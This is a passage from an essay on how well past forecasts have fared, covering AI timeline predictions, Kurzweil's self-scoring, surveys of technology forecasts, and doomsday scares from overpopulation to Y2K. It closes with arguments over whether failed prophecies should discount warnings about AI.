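The resemblance to failed predictions is less informative than it seems, because a prediction made in 1990 could have failed by 2012 only if its date for AI was less than 22 years away. Long-range forecasts are therefore mostly absent from the failed group, regardless of their quality.

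The comparison with non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert (Grace 2016, *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*). It only had a column for how the person had arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one of eight options. Exactly 62 predictions had that label. An AI researcher who gave an argument for a date could therefore count as a non-expert, while a layman who relied on experts' opinions could count as an expert. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups. The "experts" included Darrach, the *Life* journalist, but not the AI researcher Marcus Hutter. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

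Armstrong then sorted predictions from an edited version of the database by who had made them:

| Group | AI 10 to 25 years ahead | AI more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

Although these groups are small, people outside the field were much more pessimistic than those in it, so the claim that experts' forecasts resemble laypeople's no longer holds. This difference does not show that the experts were more accurate. Armstrong thought that every group except the last still tended to prefer dates 10 to 25 years ahead, though this preference is fairly weak among ordinary AI researchers. The findings of wide disagreement between forecasters and against the Maes-Garreau law also still hold, because neither depended on the mislabelled column.

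Muehlhauser sorted 65 forecasts from the collection and found that about 70% came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists that formed in the 1990s, and a series of interviews that one transhumanist conducted in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the collection had ties to the last two. The tendency to predict AI in about twenty years may therefore reflect one social circle more than AI research as a whole. Anyone interviewed in 2011 or 2012 who predicted AI in 16 to 25 years was predicting it for between 2027 and 2037, and none of those predictions has failed yet.

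### The Dartmouth proposal and its critic

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh examined a few predictions in detail and asked how believable each would have been when it was new. They repeated the claim about experts, which Grace had not yet corrected, but their case studies do not depend on that claim.

The oldest case is the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, which gave artificial intelligence its name. The organizers, who included Minsky and Shannon, thought ten people could make "a significant advance" in two months on problems such as getting machines to use language, form concepts and improve themselves. Armstrong and colleagues call this estimate wildly inaccurate, but also the most reliable one available at the time. Some of the organizers had built computers or programming languages, and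 they had divided the problem sensibly into parts. Computers could already do calculations that took people great skill, and nobody had reason to suspect that understanding an English sentence would be far harder.

Calling the forecast "wildly inaccurate" may be a little unfair, because the proposal promised an advance on only "one or more" of the problems, and Simon and Allen Newell brought a program to the workshop that could prove theorems in logic. But the organizers greatly underestimated how much work would remain after such a success.

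Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher with no background in computing, did much better. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, he predicted that the optimism would fade. He had noticed that researchers repeatedly had an early success, made large promises and then ran into unexpected difficulties. He argued that computers would struggle with ambiguous language and with context, which people handle without conscious effort. Armstrong and colleagues found him right on many points and for the right reasons. Muehlhauser, who read the report expecting to be unimpressed, came to much the same conclusion.

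But Dreyfus also wrote that computers might be near the limit of what they could do. Asked in effect what researchers could do next, he answered, "Nothing directly towards building machines which can be intelligent." For the long run, he recommended non-digital machines. Digital computers now translate, win at chess and discuss ambiguous sentences, so this part of his forecast was wrong. Muehlhauser partly defends him, arguing that by "digital computer" Dreyfus often meant one running the hand-written rules of his day. On that reading he was nearly right about everything, although it is hard to see why he would then have wanted different hardware. His score, like Kurzweil's, depends on how generously the scorer reads him.

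### How Kurzweil scored 86%

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil described the world of 2009 in enough detail for others to check. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he rated 115 of 147 predictions entirely correct and another 12 "essentially correct", or 86% in total. He rated three wrong. When he repeated the 86% figure to Fortune (2017), he gave self-driving cars by 2009 as an example of a miss. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he had earlier rated 102 of 108 predictions entirely or essentially correct.

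Others have given Kurzweil much lower scores. For Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine volunteers rated 172 statements from the book in random order. They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false, and could not decide about the rest. A second group, from the volunteering website Youtopia, was harsher, but its ratings were less rigorous because they weren't randomized or blinded. The New Atlantis notes that Alex Knapp, who reviewed the predictions for *Forbes*, found most of them wrong. The programmer Dan Luu gave the lowest score. He checked a Wikipedia list of Kurzweil's predictions, which Peter Diamandis had cited in an article repeating the 86% figure, and found 7% of it accurate.

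| Scorer | Predictions | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, earlier count | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, October 2010 | 147 for 2009 | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | Those for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | A list on Wikipedia | 7% |

One possible reason for the gap is that Kurzweil counted a late prediction as essentially correct if it was likely to come true within a few years. For example, he had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 quadrillion operations per second by 2009. In 2010 the world's fastest machine was still nearly eight times slower than that, but IBM was due to start running one that fast in 2012. He defended this rule with a hypothetical case in which a computer fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes it in 2033. He would lose his bet with Mitchell Kapor, but he thought his view of the future would still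 be closer to the truth than that of critics who expected the event centuries later or never.

That is a reasonable defence of his general outlook, but the rule explains little of the difference. Without the 12 late predictions he would still have scored 78%. Armstrong's volunteers were also lenient about dates, accepting anything that had come true by 2011.

Most of the gap comes from how people read Kurzweil's words. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this correct, citing music players pinned to blouses and jackets with many pockets for gadgets, though a computer carried in a pocket isn't really embedded in the jacket. He also marked as correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, counting cameras and music players as computers. The full prediction was about devices that make phone calls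 and access the Web, which few cameras could do in 2009. To argue that people typically had about a dozen computers on or around them, he included the printer on the desk and pointed out that some chips contain several processors.

A forecast's score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first statement false and the second true, which gives a score of one out of two. A scorer who treated the whole sentence as one prediction would give it zero out of one.

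These percentages don't account for how difficult the predictions were. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan a perfect score, mainly because Caplan makes very cautious predictions and bets against other people's rash ones. Kurzweil's predictions were often specific and surprising, so Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive. They were less impressed by his self-assessment, and concluded that his model of steady exponential growth in computing deserves more trust than he does. We would need a similar list of predictions from someone else in 1999 to know whether 42% was good, and nobody seems to have made one.

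His predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that a later group of volunteers rated 105 of them and found 24% true or weakly true and 67% false or weakly false. Many of the failed predictions were about virtual reality. For example, he expected phone calls with three-dimensional images so convincing that people might not know whether the other person was in the room.

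Luu also found that Kurzweil was wrong about life expectancy, the forecast that matters most to Kurzweil personally. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would grow by more than a year every year. It actually grew by about 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide. By 2016, he expected growth to pass a year per year by 2029, so his predicted date had moved back 18 years in the 15 years since his first forecast.

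### Forecasts that were too cautious

Sceptics have also made predictions that failed, often that a machine would never do something or would not do it for a very long time. In 1997, after Deep Blue's victory at chess, the astrophysicist Piet Hut told the *New York Times* that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat people at Go. A DeepMind program beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 19 years later. In a podcast interview in January 2022, Yann LeCun said that a system trained only on text would never learn that pushing a table moves the object on it, however powerful the system became. By 2023, chatbots were answering questions like this correctly.

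Anecdotes like these are as easy to cherry-pick as Simon's famous sentence. Forecasts by many people on questions with clear answers are better evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave 8.6%. Two companies' systems did so in July 2025. One surprise could be bad luck, but the forecasters were surprised repeatedly. Across four questions about AI progress, the superforecasters gave an average probability of about 10% to what happened, and the experts about 25%.

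The institute's current panel has also been too cautious. It expected a top score of 14% in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a benchmark of difficult programming-contest problems. A model has since scored 33% on one set of the problems, though scores on different sets may not be strictly comparable.

The panel's forecast of METR's time horizon suggests a reason for these errors. The experts' median forecast was that the longest horizon at 80% success would be 3.4 hours by the end of the year, but a new model nearly reached that before the survey closed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026, so the forecast implied about 1.2 doublings in 255 days, or one every 216 days. That is close to METR's average since 2019, but horizons had recently been doubling in about four months. At that pace, the horizon would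 exceed six hours by December. The experts may have given too much weight to the older, slower trend, or they may have expected growth to slow.

Shannon warned in 1963 that people tend to extend the past in a straight line, whereas technology often grows exponentially, so their prophecies are usually "far too conservative". He also thought nobody can foresee sudden changes of method. Forecasters may have failed to anticipate language models for both reasons.

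Few sceptics have made their predictions easy to score, but the roboticist Rodney Brooks has. On 1 January 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, running until 2050, and promised to score them every year. His first report was *Predictions Scorecard, 2019 January 01* (Brooks, 2019). He scores his own predictions, as Kurzweil did, but anyone else can score them too because he published the dates in advance.

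### Do the errors lean one way?

Until human-level AI arrives, the only forecasts of its date that can be known to be wrong are those that were too early. If it arrives in 2035, a forecast of 2075 will have missed by 40 years and a forecast of 2015 by only 20, but so far only the 2015 forecast is known to be wrong. The list of failed forecasts would contain only optimistic ones even if most forecasters were far too pessimistic, so it can't show that forecasters are always too optimistic.

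Errors in AI forecasts have varied in direction with the period and the kind of event. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be too high or too low, but in recent years many of the best-documented ones have been too low. Forecasts of when products would enter everyday use have more often been too early, as with Kurzweil's predictions about self-driving cars and virtual reality. A company can give a new model a mathematics test on the day it finishes training, but a car has to cope with rare and dangerous situations, and people have to want to buy it. Forecasts about AI models can still be too optimistic, however. *AI 2027* predicted faster progress in 2025 than occurred, according to a later self-assessment.

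For forecasts of human-level AI, spread matters more than any bias. Armstrong and colleagues found that the predicted dates in their database had a standard deviation of 26 years, excluding dates after 2100. If the average of a group of dates misses the true date by *b* years and their standard deviation is *s*, the typical (root-mean-square) error is √(*s*² + *b*²). With *s* at 26, the error is 26 years if the average is exactly right, and about 28 if the average is ten years off in either direction. Part of the spread arises because the forecasts come from six different decades. Even so, someone who picked one at random would probably have been wrong by decades, and adding a few years to correct for optimism would not have fixed this.

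## How did earlier predictions about other technologies turn out?

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which helped make forecasting a profession. It listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered "very likely" before the end of the century. A researcher can count both the successes and the failures on a list like this, rather than rely on the few famous examples that people tend to cite when they argue about forecasting.

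### Three attempts to keep score

For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked eight people with experience in science and industry to grade the list on a five-point scale. They rated fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely. They gave their highest marks to cheap worldwide communication, business computers and satellite television, and their lowest to human hibernation, missile defence and mining with nuclear explosives.

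Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, compared with at most 50% in any other field. He suggested that computing was easier to predict because its steady trend towards more power at lower cost was already visible in 1967. The economist John Kay, who reviewed the same forecasts, also thought electronics was exceptional. Someone who extended the trends of 1966 would have overestimated the change in materials, transport and medicines, and underestimated it in electronics.

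It is harder to say how bad a score of about 45% is. Kahn and Wiener wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates on their list. They gave a separate list of 25 "less likely" innovations even odds, give or take a factor of five, or a probability between 17% and 83%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, infers that they must have given each of the hundred forecasts on the main list a probability above 83%, and so were hugely overconfident. Albright's strict grading may exaggerate their overconfidence a little, because a forecast counted as accurate only if its average grade was 2 ("okay") or better. A forecast that seven judges graded "okay" and one graded "not yet" would have failed with an average of 2.125.

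Forecasters of military technology seem to have done much better. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), Kott and Perconti of the US Army Research Laboratory took 81 statements about the equipment of 2020 from works published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded them from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average grade was 0.76. As in Albright's study, forecasts about information technology were more accurate than the rest. Statements about sensors, command systems and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, compared with 0.65 for weapons, protection and vehicles.

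The largest of the three studies is *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018). Mullins and her colleagues at a consulting firm collected 769 forecasts, each made at least ten years ahead, from 16 reports on subjects such as technology, population, energy and the economy. They could check 435 of them. They counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

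| Study | Forecasts | Test of success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 innovations from one 1967 book | Average grade from eight judges | About 45% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 statements about military technology in 2020 | A tested prototype, a product for sale or a system in use, in any country | 0.76 on average |
| Mullins | 435 forecasts from 16 reports | The event happened close to the predicted date | 35% |

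Part of the difference comes from how the forecasts were judged. Kott and Perconti counted a weapon as available if any country had a working, tested version, even if no army had bought it. Many of Kahn and Wiener's failed forecasts might have passed a similar test. The military list also includes forecasts that nearly contradict each other. One author expected that aircraft and ground vehicles would not have laser weapons, while two others expected an airborne laser that could destroy another aircraft, so at least one of these forecasts was likely to be right.

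Mullins found that forecasts for more than 20 years ahead succeeded about as often (36%) as those for ten years ahead (34%). But her test allowed a 30-year forecast to be off by nine years in either direction and a ten-year forecast by only three, so the similar rates don't show that the distant future is as easy to predict. She also found that forecasts were as likely to be early as late, but she could calculate this only for events that had happened. This left out forecasts of things that still haven't happened, which were usually too optimistic.

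She reported that all the forecasting methods beat random guessing, which she estimated would succeed 21% of the time. However, her statistical test could only have shown that a method was worse than guessing, and expert panels succeeded just 16% of the time. Forecasts that extended numerical trends did much better, succeeding 48% of the time. But nearly all the expert forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND study, so the gap may reflect that study's faults more than those of experts in general. For example, the RAND panel predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket weapon by 1984, but the US Army had already introduced one, the bazooka, in 1942.

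### Why the scores prove little

Muehlhauser commissioned Mullins's study to find out how far to trust long-range forecasts. In a later essay for Open Philanthropy, he concluded that it is hard to learn much from past forecasts.

Many earlier predictions are too vague to grade. One from 1964 was that weather forecasts would be "reliable" by 1988, and another was that there would be "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000. It is unclear whether a computer that could beat the world chess champion counts as a high-IQ machine. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check. The figure was about 370 in 2000 and reached 380 around 2005. The forecast was strictly wrong, but it would pass Mullins's test, because it was off by about five years and the test allows an error of 30% of the 28-year span, or just over eight years.

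Forecasters also rarely said how confident they were. Getting half of their predictions right would be a good record if they had given each one a 50% chance, but a terrible one if they had given each 90%. As with Kurzweil's forecasts, there is also usually no comparison, such as a poll of educated people taken at the time, to show how difficult the predictions were.

Muehlhauser also doubted that the forecasters had much incentive to be accurate. As far as he could tell, nobody involved in even the most prominent forecasting studies had ever checked the results. Futurists who do check their own work tend to rate it generously. On his blog Hinesight, the futurist Andy Hines put his and his colleagues' accuracy at about 67%, but admitted that Albright's study had been "a little cold water".

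The choice of sources matters at least as much. Among the reports in Mullins's 2018 study that supplied more than 25 checked forecasts, success ranged from 16% for the RAND panel to 68% for a NASA report. For technology forecasts more than ten years ahead, an earlier study by her firm found a success rate of 14%, while the 2018 study found 37%, so someone arguing about whether long-range forecasting works could cite either number. The finding that forecasts about information technology succeed more often than those about other fields is more trustworthy, because Albright's judges and the Army scientists both reached it using separate lists written decades apart.

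### Electricity too cheap to meter

In 1954 Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, told an audience of science writers that their children would have "electrical energy too cheap to meter". Opponents of nuclear power have quoted him ever since. Its supporters often reply that he meant fusion, which his commission was studying in secret, rather than the fission that powers today's reactors.

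Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), examined the dispute in the NRC's *Too Cheap to Meter*. He found nothing in Strauss's papers to suggest that the speech was about fusion. Days after the speech, Strauss repeated the prediction when an interviewer asked him about commercial power from "atomic piles", an early name for fission reactors. When he announced the fusion programme the next year, he called fusion power a very distant prospect.

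The prediction rested on the low cost of nuclear fuel. But the president of an electricity company in Cleveland called it "a myth", because fuel made up only a small part of a customer's bill. If that part was a fifth, free fuel would have cut the bill by 20%, and customers would still have had to pay for the power station, the wires and the staff. Reactors now produce roughly a tenth of the world's electricity, and people still pay for it by the unit. The forecast was right about the engineering but wrong about the economics, for a reason people in the industry gave at the time.

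This makes the phrase a poor example of how wrong experts can be. The people who knew most about selling electricity were right, though hardly anyone quotes them. Strauss had told his audience that he was speaking for himself and that a serious government body should not make predictions. A former member of the commission said that nobody had taken the statement very seriously.

### Famines and a date for doomsday

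The biologist Paul Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s and 1980s because population was growing faster than the food supply. There were severe famines in those decades, including in Bangladesh and Ethiopia, but they killed far fewer people than he predicted. Big Think's *Fear of AI is this century's overpopulation scare* (2023) points out that the population has since grown from 3.5 billion to more than eight billion, and that farm productivity has grown faster.

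Some of Ehrlich's defenders say that action prevented the disaster. New varieties of wheat and rice were spreading across Asia as his book came out, and they greatly increased harvests, which may well have saved many people from hunger. But his prediction was still wrong, because he had written that the famines would come "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", as quoted in Wrongspeak Publishing's *The World's Wrongest Man*.

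When Ehrlich died in March 2026, the New York Times called his predictions "premature". RealClearMarkets' *Paul Ehrlich Wasn't Premature* (2026) reasonably objects to the word, since a forecast about the 1970s and 1980s cannot still come true. In 1980 Ehrlich lost his best-known bet, with the economist Julian Simon, that the prices of five metals would rise over the next ten years. The article acknowledges that 1980 was the peak of a boom in commodity prices, and that Ehrlich would have done much better over the previous decade. Although the bet was a good test of his judgment about those ten years, it was a poor test of whether the world is running out of metals.

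The physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had been even more precise. In the journal *Science* in 1960, they calculated that the human population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Their formula, in billions of people, was roughly

*N* = 179 / (2026.87 − *t*)^0.99

where *t* is the year. The exponent is almost 1, so the population doubles each time the remaining period halves. From 1960, the next doubling should take about 33 years, the one after that 17, and the next about eight.

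For some thirty years the formula was roughly right, though usually a little low. It gives 5.0 billion for 1990, when the true figure was 5.3 billion, so a critic who checked it that year would have found little wrong, even though it predicted something impossible. But it gives 6.9 billion for 2000, when there were just over six billion people, and 27 billion for 2020, when there were fewer than eight. The rate of population growth had begun to fall around 1970, as families had fewer children.

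Researchers marked the day with a "Doomsday Conference" in Vienna, where they asked whether warnings of catastrophe help prevent it or make matters worse, according to Hindustan Times' *Doomsday predictions have value, even if they're wrong*. PJ Media's *Dang It, We Missed 'Doomsday' Again* (2026) used the date to mock climate warnings as well. But von Foerster's team had said they hoped to stimulate debate about controlling population growth. They used the formula at least partly to show, correctly, that growth could not continue in the same way.

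### False alarms and averted dangers

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the danger may never have existed, or people may have averted it. Claiming that they averted it requires evidence of what would have happened otherwise, which could come from a test or from a place where nobody acted.

| Warning | What happened | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve by 1990 | Harvests outgrew population | False as stated, though action probably reduced hunger |
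| Population will become infinite in 2026 | Growth slowed after about 1970 | False |
| Computers will fail on 1 January 2000 | Few serious failures | Many faults averted; general collapse probably a false alarm |
| Industrial pollution will make the world uninhabitable | Wealthy countries cleaned up much of their air and water | Exaggerated, but action averted real harm |
| Air war will wipe out civilization | Bombers destroyed cities in the Second World War | Right about the weapon, wrong about its effect |
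| Smoke from a nuclear war will cause worldwide famine | No nuclear war since 1945 | Untested |
| Self-replicating nanomachines will consume all life | Nobody has built one | Unresolved; no date given |

The Y2K computer fault is the clearest case of action averting at least some harm. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they would read 2000 as 1900. Engineers could confirm the fault by setting a test computer's clock forward and watching the program fail. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and New Year's Day passed quietly.

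Sceptics point out that countries such as Italy and Russia spent much less on Y2K repairs and also had few problems. This is good evidence against the predictions that power grids and banks would collapse, but it doesn't show that the faults were imaginary. In the first months of 2000, a hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women and misjudged the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 of them. The repairs probably prevented many similar mistakes.

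Pollution appears on many lists of failed prophecies, including one by Ben Landau-Taylor in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He describes the warning in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) that industrial waste would poison the world, and explains why that didn't happen. In the 1970s, most wealthy countries required industry to filter and treat its waste, and manufacturers later replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer. If governments passed those laws partly because of the warnings, the warnings did some good. The same book's fear that minerals would run out looks much more like a false alarm, because according to Landau-Taylor, metals and fuels are far more abundant now than in 1972.

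The British politicians who feared air war in the early 1930s overestimated the damage it would do. Stanley Baldwin told Parliament that the next war would wipe out European civilization, mainly through bombing. Bombers destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo, but the war killed about 7% of Europe's population, and the survivors rebuilt. The attempts to disarm had failed, so nobody can credit the warnings with preventing worse destruction.

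The prediction that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cause a nuclear winter can't be proven wrong unless there is a nuclear war. Landau-Taylor argues that the models behind it have done badly, because smoke from burning oil wells in 1991 did not rise as predicted and smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 cleared faster than predicted. But the wildfire smoke did reach the stratosphere, as smoke would have to in a nuclear winter, and neither fire was much like a burning city. The evidence casts doubt on how long the darkness would last, but it doesn't settle whether there would be a famine.

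In two paragraphs of a 1986 book, the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler described "grey goo", hypothetical microscopic machines that would copy themselves until they had consumed every living thing. He had no data on such machines because nobody had made one, but bacteria show that something very small can copy itself. According to TechCentral.ie's *Don't panic! It's always been like this!*, Britain's Royal Society investigated and decided the danger was too remote to concern regulators, and by 2004 Drexler wished he had never invented the term. The scare ended because experts judged that the machines were far beyond anyone's ability to build, which is a good reason to stop worrying for now but doesn't show that they are impossible.

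### Szilard's chain reaction

For people who take warnings seriously, the favourite case is that of the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard. In September 1933 he read a newspaper report that Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Szilard soon thought of a way to do it. If a neutron split an atom and released two more neutrons, those two could split two more atoms, and so on. After 80 doublings, the reaction would have split about 10²⁴ atoms, roughly the number in half a kilogram of uranium.

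The argument was correct, but it required an element that behaved this way, and Szilard didn't know of one. He patented the idea anyway and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He then spent years investigating the wrong elements. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium, and in December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first controlled chain reaction.

This is strong evidence that an eminent expert can be wrong about what is possible, even when the event is less than ten years away. It is much weaker evidence that people with Szilard's kind of conviction are usually right, partly because of survivorship bias. Inventors who were just as sure of ideas that failed rarely appear in history books.

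Szilard's later record is mixed. In 1950 he warned that someone could build a bomb containing cobalt, which would leave deadly radiation for years and might kill everyone on Earth. According to Palladium, nobody built one, and the weather would spread the fallout too unevenly to cover the planet.

### Novels, radio and coffee

Most alarm about new technology has concerned harms less serious than the end of the world. In the eighteenth century, people worried that novel readers had "reading mania". In 1941 the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and at the cinema, and she compared some of them to alcoholics. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, the psychologist Orben (2020) noted that many parents would now be delighted if their children listened to radio plays, and that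 people say much the same about social media as they once said about radio.

Orben describes a four-stage cycle, named after Sisyphus, whom the gods condemned to push the same boulder up a hill forever. A new technology becomes popular, and people start to worry about its effect on the young. Politicians gain from the worry and ask scientists for answers. Scientists treat the technology as completely new, so they start without a theory and repeat the questions that earlier researchers asked about television or comics. Before they have clear results, another technology arrives and attention moves to it.

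She doesn't say that the old fears were false, though her account is often useful to people who want to dismiss a new one. If research always stops before it reaches a conclusion, nobody found out whether radio dramas made children more nervous. Preston's young listeners did sleep worse and have poorer health. The dramas may have caused this, or anxious children may have listened more.

People may also stop worrying about a technology simply because they get used to it. The 2023 study *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people with personal experience of a technology are less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. Experience may correct a mistaken fear, or people may stop noticing a harm once they have grown up with it.

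Yann LeCun had compared fears about AI to old fears about coffee. In *The Doomers Were Right*, an October 2025 essay, the blogger algon33 replied that many of the old fears came true. Machines put textile workers out of work, and coffee houses became meeting places for revolutionaries. Socrates complained that writing would weaken people's memories, and few people now can recite a long poem.

The textile workers are the best example, because they made a specific prediction about their own jobs and power looms soon almost eliminated hand weaving. The claim that television and the internet destroyed people's ability to read complex books is much weaker, since the essay gives no evidence for it. The prediction that "coffee will destroy the social order" is so vague that almost any revolution could confirm it. Muehlhauser had the same problem with forecasts of "reliable" weather reports. The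 blogger concedes that the pessimists got many details wrong and that most of the changes were worth it.

Fear of a technology can fade because society changes its rules in response. The 2026 paper *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* cites research on "privacy panic cycles", in which people feared portable cameras and later drones, then gradually accepted them. It suggests that some worries about AI may fade in the same way. But the camera also led two American lawyers to argue in 1890 for a legal right to privacy, which courts and legislatures gradually created. Those early complaints are part of the reason some people feel safer around cameras today.

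### The life cycle of an apocalypse

Landau-Taylor argues in his Palladium essay that fears of technological doom also follow a pattern. Intellectuals start with a sound argument that something could destroy civilization if taken to an extreme. Some then describe how it might happen within a decade or two, using looser assumptions that they state openly. Activists, journalists and novelists repeat the story without the caveats. After twenty or thirty years the public loses interest, usually without anyone refuting the original argument.

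He thinks the pattern began after the First World War. In the nineteenth century, intellectuals had worried that Britain's coal would run out and its industry would collapse, but most people paid little attention. After 1918, nearly every commentator in the West seemed to fear that new weapons would end civilization. He then traces the fear from bombers to nuclear weapons, overpopulation, pollution, global warming and, most recently, AI.

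His distinction between the careful argument and the popular story is useful because it lets a critic check which one failed. Some warnings about global warming have been wildly exaggerated, but that is no reason to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet. It would be unfair to blame scientists for a disaster film, though Landau-Taylor complains, with some justification, that many of them willingly lent their authority to the exaggerations.

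The estimate of twenty or thirty years is much less secure, because it depends on how he divides the fears. He counts fear of radiation and fear of nuclear winter as separate episodes. Counting both as fear of nuclear war would give a single episode that has lasted about eighty years and isn't over. Most Americans in YouGov's 2023 poll still had that fear, and in January 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists set its Doomsday Clock to 85 seconds before midnight.

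Several writers applied the same kind of comparison to AI in 2026. An essay in the New York Times that September placed Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in a series of panics that included those over climate change and Covid. According to *Gândirea apocaliptică*, Antena 3's Romanian summary, the essay's main complaint is that people extend a rising trend and call the result humanity's possible fate. The essay argues that even if they only want to prevent that fate, their warning sounds like prophecy and leaves out much of how people behave. It accepts that some of these panics will prove better founded than others.

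TechCentral.ie's columnist is more confident, and predicts that in thirty years someone will be writing about the great AI panic of the 2020s. Big Think suggested in 2023 that anyone who predicts doom should name the date by which they will admit to being wrong. Ehrlich would have had to admit he was wrong by 1990. The suggestion works for forecasts with deadlines, but Szilard could not have named a date in 1933, because he didn't know when anyone would find the right element.

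## What do failed predictions of the past prove about AI?

Wikipedia lists dates on which people publicly predicted the end of the world. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) counts more than 200 such predictions, most of them from Judaism, Christianity and Islam. Thelot argues that warnings about AI follow the same plot, and concludes that they matter less for policy than as "an expression of repressed ancient anxieties".

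The argument is stronger if it relies on how often such predictions fail rather than on the plot. People have predicted many times that something would soon end the world or completely remake it, and they were wrong. Many were intelligent and sincere, and their reasons convinced others at the time. So another prediction of this kind is probably wrong too, even if the reasons for it sound good. In *The Rage of the AI Guy*, the essayist Freddie deBoer adds that today's forecasters cannot escape this conclusion by claiming to be smarter than their predecessors, because their predecessors thought the same about themselves.

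People can use this argument without finding a mistake in the new forecast. Most people delete an email from a stranger offering them a share of an inheritance without checking whether the inheritance exists, because they know how such emails turn out. Whether people can treat AI forecasts the same way depends on how closely those forecasts resemble earlier forecasts of doom.

### Coffee and halibut

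Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who co-wrote *AI 2027*, discussed a weaker version of the argument in a 2024 essay on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was responding to an online thread about old fears of coffee, and he summarized its argument as saying that people once worried about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and therefore AI will be safe. He compared this to saying that a foolish person once denied that halibut are fish, and therefore AI is a kind of fish.

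Alexander looked for a better argument behind the thread. One possibility was that most technologies don't go wrong, but people argue the same way from overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another was that the world never ends. But the overpopulation and global cooling scares were about many people dying, not everyone, and he pointed out that the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS did kill many people. This reply is a little hasty, because a disaster only counts as a successful prophecy if somebody predicted it, and he didn't say who had predicted these.

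Another possibility is that the mistaken fear of coffee is an existence proof, a single case showing that people can be wrong to worry. Alexander replied that this only refutes someone who is completely certain that AI is dangerous, and few people are. You can be very confident that you won't win the lottery while knowing that somebody did.

The coffee example could also be one piece of evidence among many. Alexander compared it to an article which says that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. Good tanks might make a Russian victory slightly more likely, though they don't decide a war. How much a reader should learn from the article depends on how the writer chose to write about tanks. If the writer was looking for points in Russia's favour, the tanks show only that Russia is ahead in at least one respect out of perhaps a hundred, which nobody doubted. The coffee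 example has the same problem, because even if 99 out of 100 scares had come true, someone who wanted a false alarm could still have picked the one that didn't.

Alexander then noticed that he had accepted an argument of this kind when it supported his own side. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns about AI, likes to point out that Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had found this a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. But people have also called perpetual motion impossible, and they were right. He admitted that he couldn't explain why Russell's example was any better than the coffee example, and ended the essay still unsure what people who use such arguments are thinking.

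### Do people predict too much doom?

The best defence of the coffee comparison is that it reminds people of a general tendency to exaggerate dangers. One example is enough to bring to mind many other panics that came to nothing, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. If people usually exaggerate dangers, it makes sense to discount the next warning before looking at its details.

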